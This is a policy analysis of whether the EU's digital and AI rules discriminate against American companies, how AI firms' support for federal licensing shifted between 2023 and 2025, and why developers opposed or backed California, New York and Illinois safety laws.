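| February 2025 | Trump | Digital taxes, rules and fines | Heavier burden on US companies |
| April 2025 | US Mission to the EU | **AI Act (Code of Practice)** | Excessive burden |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | Different standards for US companies |
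| August 2025 | US administration | **AI Act (Code of Practice)** | US companies forced to sign |
| August 2025 | Trump | Digital taxes, digital services and markets laws | Discrimination; a pass for China |
| December 2025 | US Trade Representative | Lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives | Discrimination |
| June 2026 | Trump | Digital taxes | New taxes |
| July 2026 | Lawmakers, Greer and Trump | DMA and DSA | Discrimination; fines |
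| October 2026 | US administration | DMA | Enforcement too strict |

The administration has also opposed AI rules at home. In the same month as the Trade Representative's threat, it ordered a task force to challenge AI laws in states such as California, and nobody attributes California's regulation of OpenAI to hostility toward Americans. The administration's dislike of the Code can therefore be explained without assuming that the EU is targeting American companies. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, observes that the two sides were gradually moving closer on AI governance even as they grew more distrustful of each other, and considers Trump's attempt to annex Greenland a turning point for European officials. Some of the anger on both sides has little to do with what the digital rules require.

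### Discrimination in law and in effect

ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, makes the most careful version of the charge in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). It distinguishes discrimination in law, where a government intends to treat a group worse, from discrimination in effect, where a rule falls more heavily on the group without that intent. Intent can be visible in a law's text, or a critic can infer it from how the law came about and how officials apply it.

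ITIF concedes that the DMA names no American company and does not discriminate on its face. To count as a gatekeeper, a company needs annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, plus a service with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. But five of the seven gatekeepers are American, and so are 21 of the 23 services the rules cover. The other two gatekeepers are ByteDance and the Dutch company Booking.com.

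ITIF infers intent from remarks by Andreas Schwab, the German politician who led the European Parliament's work on the DMA. He said the law should focus on "the top five" companies, and not include a European one merely to "appease the U.S." ITIF also points out that the thresholds measure a company's total size rather than its power in any one market. Spotify or SAP could dominate a market and escape the DMA, while a larger American company that dominates no market would be covered. Britain's equivalent law requires regulators to show that a company has market power before covering it. These are good arguments, and the last is probably the hardest for the EU to answer.

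Trade law has a test for this called national treatment. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a country that has opened a sector to foreign suppliers must treat them no less favorably than its own similar suppliers. Identical rules can fail the test if they change the conditions of competition in favor of domestic companies. Section 301 also counts a denial of national treatment as discriminatory, but it lets the United States act against practices it considers unfair even if they aren't discriminatory.

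The United States lost a case of this kind. The 2009 tobacco law that Philip Morris supported banned flavored cigarettes but exempted menthol. American companies made most of the menthol cigarettes sold in the country, while most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the law treated Indonesian clove cigarettes less favorably than similar American menthol cigarettes, although the law did not distinguish between cigarettes by country of origin.

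The clove case shows that a critic has to identify a similar domestic product that escaped the rule, not just count the foreign companies under it. ITIF reports that American institutions produced 40 notable AI models in 2024, Chinese institutions 15 and European institutions 3. If the EU had applied a duty to all 58 models, the rule would have been even-handed, although 69 percent of the models it covered would have been American, 26 percent Chinese and 5 percent European. To show discrimination, a critic would need evidence that the duty applied to a larger share of American models than of comparable European ones.

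### Where the AI Act's burden falls

Critics have a weaker case against the AI Act than against the DMA. The Act has no revenue test for model providers, so a small European lab that trains a large enough model has the same duties as Google. The Act's stated purpose doesn't support the critics either, since Recital 21 calls for a level playing field. The early suggestion in the European Parliament to bind only the largest providers would have resembled Schwab's "top five", but it was dropped in the negotiations.

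American developers are most exposed in the systemic-risk class. All three models that Epoch AI was tracking above 10^26 operations in May 2026 came from American companies. Exact national totals above the EU's threshold of 10^25 are hard to establish. Europe's share is almost certainly small, but it probably isn't zero, since Epoch has estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train.

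Published figures allow a rough estimate of the computation used to train Chinese models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that a model learns from. In models that use only part of their network at a time, only the active parameters count.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10^25? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
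| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |

Both Chinese models fell below about a third of the threshold, although they competed with models above it. An American company could fairly say that important Chinese rivals escaped the presumption of systemic risk, but they did so through efficient training, and an American lab that trained as efficiently would have escaped it too. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. When it does, it may consider the model's reach, which the Act presumes to be high once the model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This criterion resembles the DMA's, and it could weigh more heavily on companies with large customer bases, many of which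 are American.

The rules could cost either European or American companies proportionally more. If testing and documentation cost €10 million a year, that would be 5 percent of revenue for a European start-up with revenue of €200 million, but 0.05 percent for an American company with €20 billion. The maximum fine, however, is normally 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU could therefore owe 15 percent of its EU sales, while one that makes three-fifths of its sales there could owe 5 percent. ITIF objects to the DMA's global fines for much the same reason. The difference depends on where a company sells, so a French developer with most of its customers in America would be just as exposed as an American company with the same share of sales in the EU.

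The European Commission lists 21 full signatories to the Code, of which at least nine have headquarters in Europe and eight in the United States. Cohere is Canadian, Bria AI is Israeli, and two small signatories, AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo, are not classified here. xAI, which is also American, is not counted because it signed only one chapter. No Chinese company has signed. Because signing is voluntary, these numbers don't measure the burden of the law, but they make it harder to argue that the Commission pressed only American companies to sign.

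### The European replies

TechInformed reported that a Commission spokesperson answered the December 2025 threat by saying the EU's tech rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies". This is a fair description of the duties for AI models, but a less convincing one of the DMA, which deliberately puts special duties on a few companies. After the Google fine, another spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, defended the DMA by saying that gatekeepers must ensure a level playing field. He meant that the largest companies should have to give smaller ones a chance, which may require rules that don't bind everyone.

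Google's €890 million fine was about $1 billion, or a quarter of one percent of the $403 billion in revenue that its parent company, Alphabet, reported for the previous year. Greer's comparison of the fine with the EU budget mostly reflects how small that budget is and how large Google has become.

European companies' complaints are better evidence against the charge as it applies to AI. Mistral had asked for a pause in the AI Act's duties, and SAP and Spotify had joined Meta's letter about inconsistent regulation. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened to retaliate against all three for the EU's treatment of American companies. If the EU had written its AI rules to protect European businesses, these companies would have had less reason to object. They might still prefer AI rules that hurt their American competitors more, but they publicly complained about uncertainty and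 cost, as Meta did.

Retaliation could create the inequality that the administration says it opposes. Mistral has the same EU duties as OpenAI, so an American fee on Mistral's services would impose a cost that OpenAI doesn't have. Section 301 also allows tariffs on unrelated goods, which could affect companies such as steelmakers that have no say in how the Commission treats Google. In November 2025, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested that the United States could change its approach to steel and aluminum tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the Commission's competition chief, called this blackmail, according to ITIF.

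### Can a company want universal rules and call this one hostile?

A company that asks for rules that bind everyone can't reasonably treat a rule as hostile just because the rule binds it too. It might reasonably object if the rule affects it more than its rivals. In the two-company model, the sincere company gained 2 from a universal rule. If the rule burdened that company more than its rival and sent the rival business worth 3, the company would end up 1 worse off and could honestly oppose the rule.

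An American developer relying on this exception would have to name the rival that gains and explain how. Mistral is a poor candidate because it has the same duties and less revenue to pay for them. DeepSeek is a better one, since it may have avoided the heavier duties and has fewer assets in Europe for the Commission to threaten. But European developers have to compete with DeepSeek too, so a failure to enforce the rules in China would not be favoritism toward Europe. Trade lawyers would instead apply most-favored-nation treatment, a separate principle that requires a country to treat foreign companies from different countries alike.

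Uneven enforcement would justify the complaint more clearly. The AI Office sent formal requests to companies on three continents, but the two that may soon face proceedings, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both American. The break-ins that both disclosed are sufficient reason to investigate them. If the AI Office did not investigate a comparable incident at Mistral or Alibaba, the complaint would deserve to be taken seriously.

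The developers have mostly left it to politicians to accuse the EU of targeting American companies. Meta is the clear exception, since Kaplan made that accusation about the DMA. Google's Kent Walker blamed the July 2026 fine on "a small group of self-serving complainants", and a company spokesperson thanked the administration for its engagement. Google thus welcomed help from officials who said the EU was targeting Americans, but did not make the accusation itself in those statements. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did not immediately comment on Trump's announcement.

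In *Meta won't sign EU's AI Code, but who will?*, Kroet and Hess collected the reasons OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gave in July 2025 for their positions on the Code. None was that the Code targeted American companies. Microsoft's Brad Smith had said he wanted the company to be "a voice of reason" as geopolitical tensions rose. xAI did not make the charge when it objected to parts of the Code, and neither Mistral nor the main Chinese developers have any known position on it. Public silence isn't conclusive, because Trump's 2025 memorandum ordered a process for American businesses to report foreign rules that harmed them disproportionately.

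Meta's complaint about different standards doesn't explain its refusal to sign the Code. According to Euronews, Kaplan said in February 2025 that the company would not sign, two months before he compared the DMA decision to a tariff and five months before the Code's final text appeared. If Meta's main worry was that Europe held American companies to a separate standard, the AI Act should have been easier to accept than the DMA, because Mistral had to follow it too.

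## What became of the 2023 calls for a federal licensing agency?

OpenAI asked for a federal licensing agency in May 2023. Two years later, Sam Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Federal licensing would have covered the whole American market, so complaints about EU rules or state laws would not have applied to it.

### What Altman proposed

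Altman testified on May 16, 2023, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed three. He would create an agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the license. He would set safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), he asked for licensing or registration, and registration alone could be a much lighter requirement.

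The license was meant for future models. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of 2023 didn't need a new agency, but that systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) would. He said a threshold based on computing power would be easiest to write, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. By Altman's account, GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would not have needed a license, so the proposal would have placed little burden on the company at first.

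Altman wanted the strictest rules to apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Smaller companies and open-source projects would still have to follow some rules, but not rules so demanding that only a large company could comply. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside him, warned that regulation could keep small competitors out while changing little else. Altman's proposed exemption partly addresses that concern, as did OpenAI's later request to California, but it would not help a competitor just large enough to need a license.

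Altman also said that effective rules would eventually need to be global, and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, as a precedent. But he thought the United States should "lead here and do things first", partly because its control over advanced chips would give it influence over other countries. Asked about the dangers of a new agency, he first named the risk of slowing American companies so much that China or someone else moved ahead. So in 2023 he was already worried about rivals that American rules would not cover, but was still willing for the United States to regulate first.

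### Where the other developers stood

Microsoft, then OpenAI's main investor and its supplier of computing power, endorsed Altman's call nine days later in a policy blueprint, *Governing AI*. The blueprint supported a new regulator and proposed two kinds of license. Developers would need a license to train and release highly capable models. They would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, and let internal and outside experts test the model before release. The data centers that ran these models would need a separate license, based on their physical security and cybersecurity.

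Like SB 1047's later rule for computing clusters, the second license could have reached foreign labs that rented American computing power. It would also have burdened Microsoft, which runs one of the largest cloud businesses. But Microsoft could probably have met the conditions more easily than a small cloud company. Every covered developer would also have had to rent from a licensed operator or become one. The proposal is therefore consistent with both a sincere wish for regulation and an attempt to gain from competitors' higher costs.

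IBM opposed the idea, at least initially. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she answered, "I don't think so", but said that some tools might need a license. Later in the hearing she agreed with Senator Cory Booker that a specialized agency might be needed. That September, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, publicly opposed an AI licensing regime altogether.

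Google asked governments to have existing regulators in each sector update their rules to cover AI, in a white paper that Microsoft quoted in its blueprint the same month. In June, Google told the Commerce Department that it favored a central standards body to support those regulators, rather than a single AI agency. The disagreement was about the kind of rule, since neither design would have exempted Google's competitors.

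Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, including tests by third parties and national security experts. This requirement would have much the same effect as a license, though he didn't make a licensing agency the center of his proposal.

Meta has no known position on the spring 2023 licensing proposal. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in October that regulating AI research would be counterproductive, and accused companies that asked for it of seeking regulatory capture. LeCun often spoke for himself, so his comments are weak evidence of Meta's view. Elon Musk, who had just founded xAI, said in September that AI needed a referee. Mistral and the main Chinese developers have no known position.

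### The proposals that senators wrote

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework in September 2023 that closely followed the licensing idea. The one-page text from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body. To get a license, they would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants.

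The framework differed from Altman's proposal in two ways that would have mattered to OpenAI. It gave GPT-4 as an example of a model to be covered, although Altman had said licensing was for later systems. It also would have let private citizens sue AI companies for harms such as breaches of privacy. Altman had told senators that companies should bear clear responsibility, but hadn't committed to a particular form of liability. OpenAI could therefore have objected to the text in good faith, though it has no known public position on it.

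In *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), testimony given days after the framework appeared, Microsoft's Brad Smith called it "a strong and positive step" and specifically supported licensing under an independent body. Quartz (2023) quoted him comparing the license to a driver's license, in that a company couldn't make a model available until it had one. This is step three on the five-step scale of support, and the clearest case of a major AI company backing a federal licensing proposal in this period. But the framework was a one-page outline, which is easier to support than a bill because it leaves open how strict the tests would be and how long a license would take.

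Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023). The framework never became law. Georgetown's AGORA database of AI policy lists it only as proposed (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023).

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a narrower framework in a letter published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024). The framework would have required the most advanced developers to guard against extreme risks from biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. That December, the four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan turned it into a bill, S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024).

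The bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, and the procedure would have worked like this:

1. The office designs an evaluation for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. It measures how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.
2. A developer runs the evaluation before deployment and sends in the results.
3. The office may open a review, which it must finish within 90 days. It checks whether the developer has reduced the risks sufficiently.
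4. If not, the head of the office may prohibit deployment. The developer can ask for a second review, also limited to 90 days, or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

This is effectively a license. A 90-day review would not have seemed long in 2023, when Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating GPT-4 before releasing it.

S. 5616's coverage was also fairly broad. It applied to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and "accessible to users in the United States". It had no exemption for foreign companies or those with low revenue, and its definition of deployment included open-source releases. As written, it would have covered a Chinese lab offering a large enough model to Americans as clearly as it covered OpenAI. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud services would have had to check the identity of foreign customers.

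No frontier developer has a known position on either the framework or the bill. Romney introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, and it expired when that Congress ended on January 3, so companies' silence on it means very little. Their silence on the earlier framework is slightly more informative because they had eight months to comment.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again in September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have set up a Department of Energy testing program for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have had to take part and provide any requested information before deploying a model, or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill did not require models to pass the tests before release. The senators had moved from a license to compulsory testing, with a permanent system to follow later. No frontier developer is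 known to have endorsed even this weaker requirement.

| Proposal | Core duty | Fate | Known company positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (September 2023) | Hold a license, conditional on testing and other safeguards | Remained an outline | Microsoft in favor; IBM against licensing in general |
| Extreme-risk framework and S. 5616 (April and December 2024) | Evaluate for weapons and cyber risks; the government could block release | Expired in January 2025 | None |
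| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) | Take part in federal testing before release | Not enacted | None |

### What the companies asked for in 2025

By the time of the last bill, the companies' requests had changed. In January 2025, President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The White House then invited proposals for an AI action plan that would strengthen American dominance and avoid unnecessary burdens on business.

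OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not ask for a licensing agency in their submissions. In its March reply, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the government and AI companies that would give participating companies relief from state laws. It also warned about DeepSeek and asked for restrictions on models produced in China. Google also asked for federal preemption of state rules on frontier models. Anthropic wanted the government to build up its capacity to test powerful models, foreign or domestic, for national security risks. This was the closest of the three to a 2023 proposal, but it concerned the government's own capability, while Amodei had earlier asked for tests that developers would have to pass.

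Altman testified before the Senate Commerce Committee on May 8, 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted him as asking for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", and contrasted this with his 2023 appearance. His remark that prior approval would be disastrous answered a question from Senator Ted Cruz, who had described a heavy-handed system like the EU's. The question was loaded, and Altman might have answered differently about a narrow review such as the one in S. 5616. Still, he had earlier proposed tests that a model must pass before release, and he did not defend them in his answer. Brad Smith also testified, and his prepared statement concentrated on infrastructure, skills and exports.

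OpenAI had moved from step two of the five-step scale, a specific proposal of its own, back to step one, a general call for some regulation. Cruz's hypothetical rule was national, so coverage was not the reason OpenAI opposed prior approval.

### Why the position changed

The evidence does not suggest that OpenAI's support for licensing fell because it found its models less dangerous than it had feared. If that were the reason, its estimates of risk should have fallen too, and it should have been able to say what it had learned. Instead, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. Altman had called the ability to help create new biological agents a good threshold for licensing. That is a higher bar, but the models were getting closer to it. He had also written the month before that OpenAI was confident it knew how to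 build artificial general intelligence, the technology for which he had wanted the license.

A political explanation fits the timing better. If companies ask for what the government in power might grant, several should soften their requests at about the same time, and ask for more when the political mood changes. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic made less demanding federal proposals after Trump took office. Google's position changed less, but it had never wanted the agency. Politics can explain why Altman stopped calling for licensing, but it explains less well why he condemned prior approval, since he could have said only that the details would matter.

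Competition had also changed. DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 showed that a Chinese lab could come close to the best American models, and companies were releasing models faster. The Financial Times reported in April that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days, so a 90-day review would have been much more disruptive than in 2023. If competition was why OpenAI's position changed, it should have objected mainly to rules that left out Chinese developers, and been more open to a rule that made everyone selling to Americans wait the same 90 days. On paper, S. 5616 was such a rule. OpenAI instead asked for voluntary duties at home and restrictions on Chinese models. That is consistent with a fear of losing customers abroad, where no American review could delay a Chinese release, but a company that still wanted the license and worried only about who it covered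 wouldn't ask for that.

The evidence is mixed for the least charitable explanation, that OpenAI never meant its offer. OpenAI is not known to have endorsed the Blumenthal-Hawley framework, and Altman was soon complaining of overregulation in Europe, as one would expect if the offer was insincere. However, an insincere company would have kept its support general, and Altman had been fairly specific in Washington. His European complaint was also partly about a high-risk label for existing models, which he had never offered to license. Congress never came close to a vote on licensing, so OpenAI never had to choose between keeping its promise and avoiding the burden of a license.

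The political and competitive explanations together account for most of the record, while the first explanation accounts for little of it. Insincerity is harder to rule out, because OpenAI's offer never had a chance of being accepted, so the company could make it and drop it with little consequence.

In June 2026, OpenAI again proposed mandatory evaluation before release, which suggests that the 2025 retreat was at least partly due to that year's politics. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 could have refused a license, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's new proposal could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

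## Why did firms oppose state laws that cover every developer?

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to any company doing business in the state, as Lovely noted in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (2024). Moving to Texas would not have exempted a developer, and a Chinese developer with Californian customers would have had the same duties as OpenAI. The laws that California, New York and Illinois passed later also cover developers from elsewhere. A company that opposed one of these bills therefore couldn't complain that a large competitor selling in the same state was exempt. It had to argue that the bill was unequal in some other way, or object on other grounds.

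### The objections to SB 1047

SB 1047 was much stricter than the state laws that followed. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to assess before release whether it could cause critical harm, and to hire outside auditors. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused deaths or serious damage, the fine could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing, and 30 percent for a repeat offense.

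OpenAI's objections would have applied to almost any state law on the subject. It wrote to Senator Wiener that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security that federal agencies had the expertise to manage. It argued that if states hired their own specialists, they would compete with the federal government for scarce talent. It also warned that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill in its letter, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

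The point about expertise is a good argument against having a state test whether models could help make bioweapons, since the testers may need classified information. But SB 1047 left the testing to developers and their auditors. California's attorney general might still have had to judge in court whether a developer's precautions against such weapons were reasonable, a hard task for a state office. Anthropic (2024) suggested to Newsom that California could rely on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI. The company agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle these risks, but doubted that Congress would act in time.

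The warning that companies would avoid California is weaker. OpenAI quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, on the risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would not have exempted a company that still sold to Californians. Withholding a model would have avoided the law, but it would have left one of the world's largest economies to competitors willing to comply. Founders might still avoid a state they consider hostile, though the loss would fall mainly on California. CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) reports Wiener saying that people had predicted a similar exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law and that it did not happen.

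Google also warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to CalMatters. Reuters attributed a similar remark to Meta in a report carried by ThePrint.

Meta objected mainly to the duties themselves. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote in June 2024 that the bill required safety tests for which no benchmarks existed and placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta feared that developers would stop publishing models if they could be held responsible for whatever other people did with them. This objection comes closest to identifying a real inequality between competitors covered by the bill, because OpenAI kept its best models on its own servers and Meta did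 not. However, a federal law with the same duties would have treated Meta just as unequally.

The other American developers were less hostile. A Microsoft lobbyist told Lovely that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported the bill. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if it was amended, mainly to stop the state from enforcing the rules before any harm had occurred. After getting many of the amendments it wanted, it told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain.

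One of the reasons Anthropic gave in favor of SB 1047, a state bill, was close to the universality argument. Anthropic noted that some developers still had no published plan for managing catastrophic risks and that others had vague ones. The bill would have required every covered developer to adopt a plan and be honest about it.

In its letter, OpenAI also listed three federal bills it supported. One would have given the AI Safety Institute a legal basis, another would have widened access to research computing, and the third was about AI education. None of them would have required OpenAI to test a model or hold back a dangerous one. Senator Romney and his colleagues had published a framework with such duties four months earlier, but OpenAI did not mention it. So OpenAI was asking California to defer to the federal government without backing a comparable federal duty.

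Newsom objected to the bill's coverage because it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. In his veto message, he rejected the view that regulation should be left to Washington, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act.

### When does a patchwork matter?

Two business coalitions argued for federal action throughout the debate over SB 1047. In March, a coalition led by CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, warned that the bill would "add more confusion" to AI regulation. The other coalition later asked Newsom for a veto and called the risks "global issues warranting federal solutions" in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024).

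Differences between state laws can give a company an honest reason to oppose them, even when they bind all its rivals. Suppose a company values the benefit of a safety law at 12 and pays 10 to comply, so it gains 2. A second state then passes a law with the same purpose but different forms and deadlines, which costs the company another 4 and adds nothing to safety. The company now loses 2 overall, even though both laws bind every competitor. If the second state had copied the first state's law, complying might have cost only 0.5 more, and the company would still gain 1.5.

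In this example, the patchwork is a reason to oppose the second law or ask that it match the first, but a poor reason to oppose the first. SB 1047 would have been the first state law of its kind, and other states could have copied it, as New York and Illinois later built on SB 53. The objection was stronger by August 2025, when OpenAI cited about 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, though few concerned the safety of frontier models.

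OpenAI has also accepted differences between states on other subjects. Its SB 1047 letter said that states could make their own policies on deepfakes and bias in hiring. A company selling nationwide would have to keep track of those policies too. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it strongly supported SB 1119, a California bill on children's safety with companion chatbots. National security better explains which state laws OpenAI accepted and which it opposed in 2024 than the cost of inconsistent laws does.

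### The substitute offered to California

SB 53 dropped SB 1047's limits on releasing models and focused on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but OpenAI asked Newsom to accept a signature on the EU Code or a federal safety agreement in its place. Lehane (2025) argued that these arrangements allowed reviews "that a state simply cannot do", because some tests require sensitive information.

SB 53 did not require the state to do any such testing, and a federal testing agreement might have covered none of the bill's duties on disclosure, incident reports and whistleblowers. The substitute would also have made obligations less equal, since one developer could have followed the Code, another a privately negotiated agreement, and a third the California statute. A company mainly concerned that its competitors follow the same rules would have had reason to dislike that result.

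The final law adopted the reasonable part of the proposal. According to the Assembly committee, California's emergency services office may accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's incident-reporting rules if it is at least as strict and aims to reduce catastrophic risk. Companies can then avoid reporting twice, but they must still report. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization" with the federal government, and Meta called the law a positive step, as quoted in a letter to congressional leaders from Rep. Matsui's office (2025) and other House members.

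Accounts differ on whether OpenAI opposed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, records no public stance by OpenAI on the bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, writes that the company lobbied against it. Both could be right, because a company can try to replace a bill's duties without formally opposing the bill.

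Trade associations were more openly critical. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed SB 53, while CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it. TechNet's members in 2024 included Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic endorsed the bill, so TechNet's position can't be taken as the view of every member.

Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 to meet the opposition's concerns. They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. This exempted more competitors from the heavier duties, which is the opposite of what a large developer would want if it accepted the universality argument. But some of the associations also represent smaller companies, which had good reason to ask for a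 higher threshold.

### New York and Illinois

Most of the known industry opposition to New York's RAISE Act came from associations. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta as an opponent because of the positions of Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA. The institute also reports that a group with ties to Google said the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support and again asked for a federal law.

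| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) | Federal limits on state AI laws (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Proposed a substitute; welcomed the law after signing | Supportive at signing | Sought relief for companies in a voluntary federal program |
| Anthropic | Conditional, then cautious support | Endorsed | Supportive at signing | Opposed the moratorium |
| Google | Opposed | None known; TechNet opposed unless amended | None known; an industry group opposed | Asked for preemption |
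| Meta | Opposed | None known before signing; then called it a positive step | Opposition through associations | Supported preemption |
| Microsoft | Neutral; preferred a national law | None known | None known | Lobbyists reportedly sought the moratorium |
| xAI | Musk in favor | None known | None known | None known |

Mistral and the main Chinese developers have no known position on any of these.

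In 2026, OpenAI backed Illinois's SB 3444, a bill to protect frontier developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. This was consistent with its letter on SB 1047, where it described as a benefit that a developer's liability would depend partly on the quality of its safety plan.

OpenAI's support for a state liability shield is harder to reconcile with its worry about a patchwork of state laws. A shield in one state makes the law as uneven across the country as a safety duty in one state would, but the shield, unlike the duty, would have lowered OpenAI's costs. In July, OpenAI's Lehane also praised SB 315, the Illinois law that requires outside audits, for complementing California's disclosure rules.

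### A bar on state laws with nothing in its place

In 2025, Congress considered a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing any law on AI or automated decision-making for ten years, according to Orrick's *California attorney general, consortium releases letter urging U.S. Senate to drop state* (2025). The provision would have completely removed the patchwork of state laws, but it contained no national safety duty.

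Several developers wanted something like the ten-year moratorium on state rules. In March, before the House took up the moratorium, OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal partnership that would have exempted participating companies from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane said in a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal that part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff". Google and Meta also argued for preemption that year. In June the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

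Support for the moratorium doesn't by itself prove that a company was insincere, because even the sincere company in the two-company model gains from preemption alone. But the sincere company gains more if preemption comes with a national duty, so it has a reason to ask for one. Amodei opposed the moratorium and asked for a national transparency standard instead. OpenAI's March proposal offered voluntary cooperation, and the companies whose lobbyists reportedly sought the moratorium are not known to have asked for a binding safety duty alongside it.

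Firms that supported the moratorium may have had other laws in mind. The moratorium would also have blocked state rules on matters such as hiring and deepfakes, which could easily have mattered more to Microsoft or Meta than an unfinished California bill on catastrophic risk. A supporter could also argue that a pause would give Congress time to write a proper national law.

But the moratorium on state rules would have weakened the incentive to support a universal federal duty. In the model, replacing state rules that are in force with such a duty raises the reluctant company's payoff by 2, so the company might support it. Once a moratorium has removed the state rules, the same duty lowers its payoff by 6, so the company would oppose it.

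The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters tried again that November through the annual defense bill, and Matsui and the other House members objected that no meaningful federal protections were in place.

Meanwhile, the White House was preparing an executive order. Transformer published a draft, dated November 19, that would have created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and withheld some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. The draft called SB 53 "complex and burdensome". It also directed officials to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could have been a universal rule, but the draft did not require officials to adopt one.

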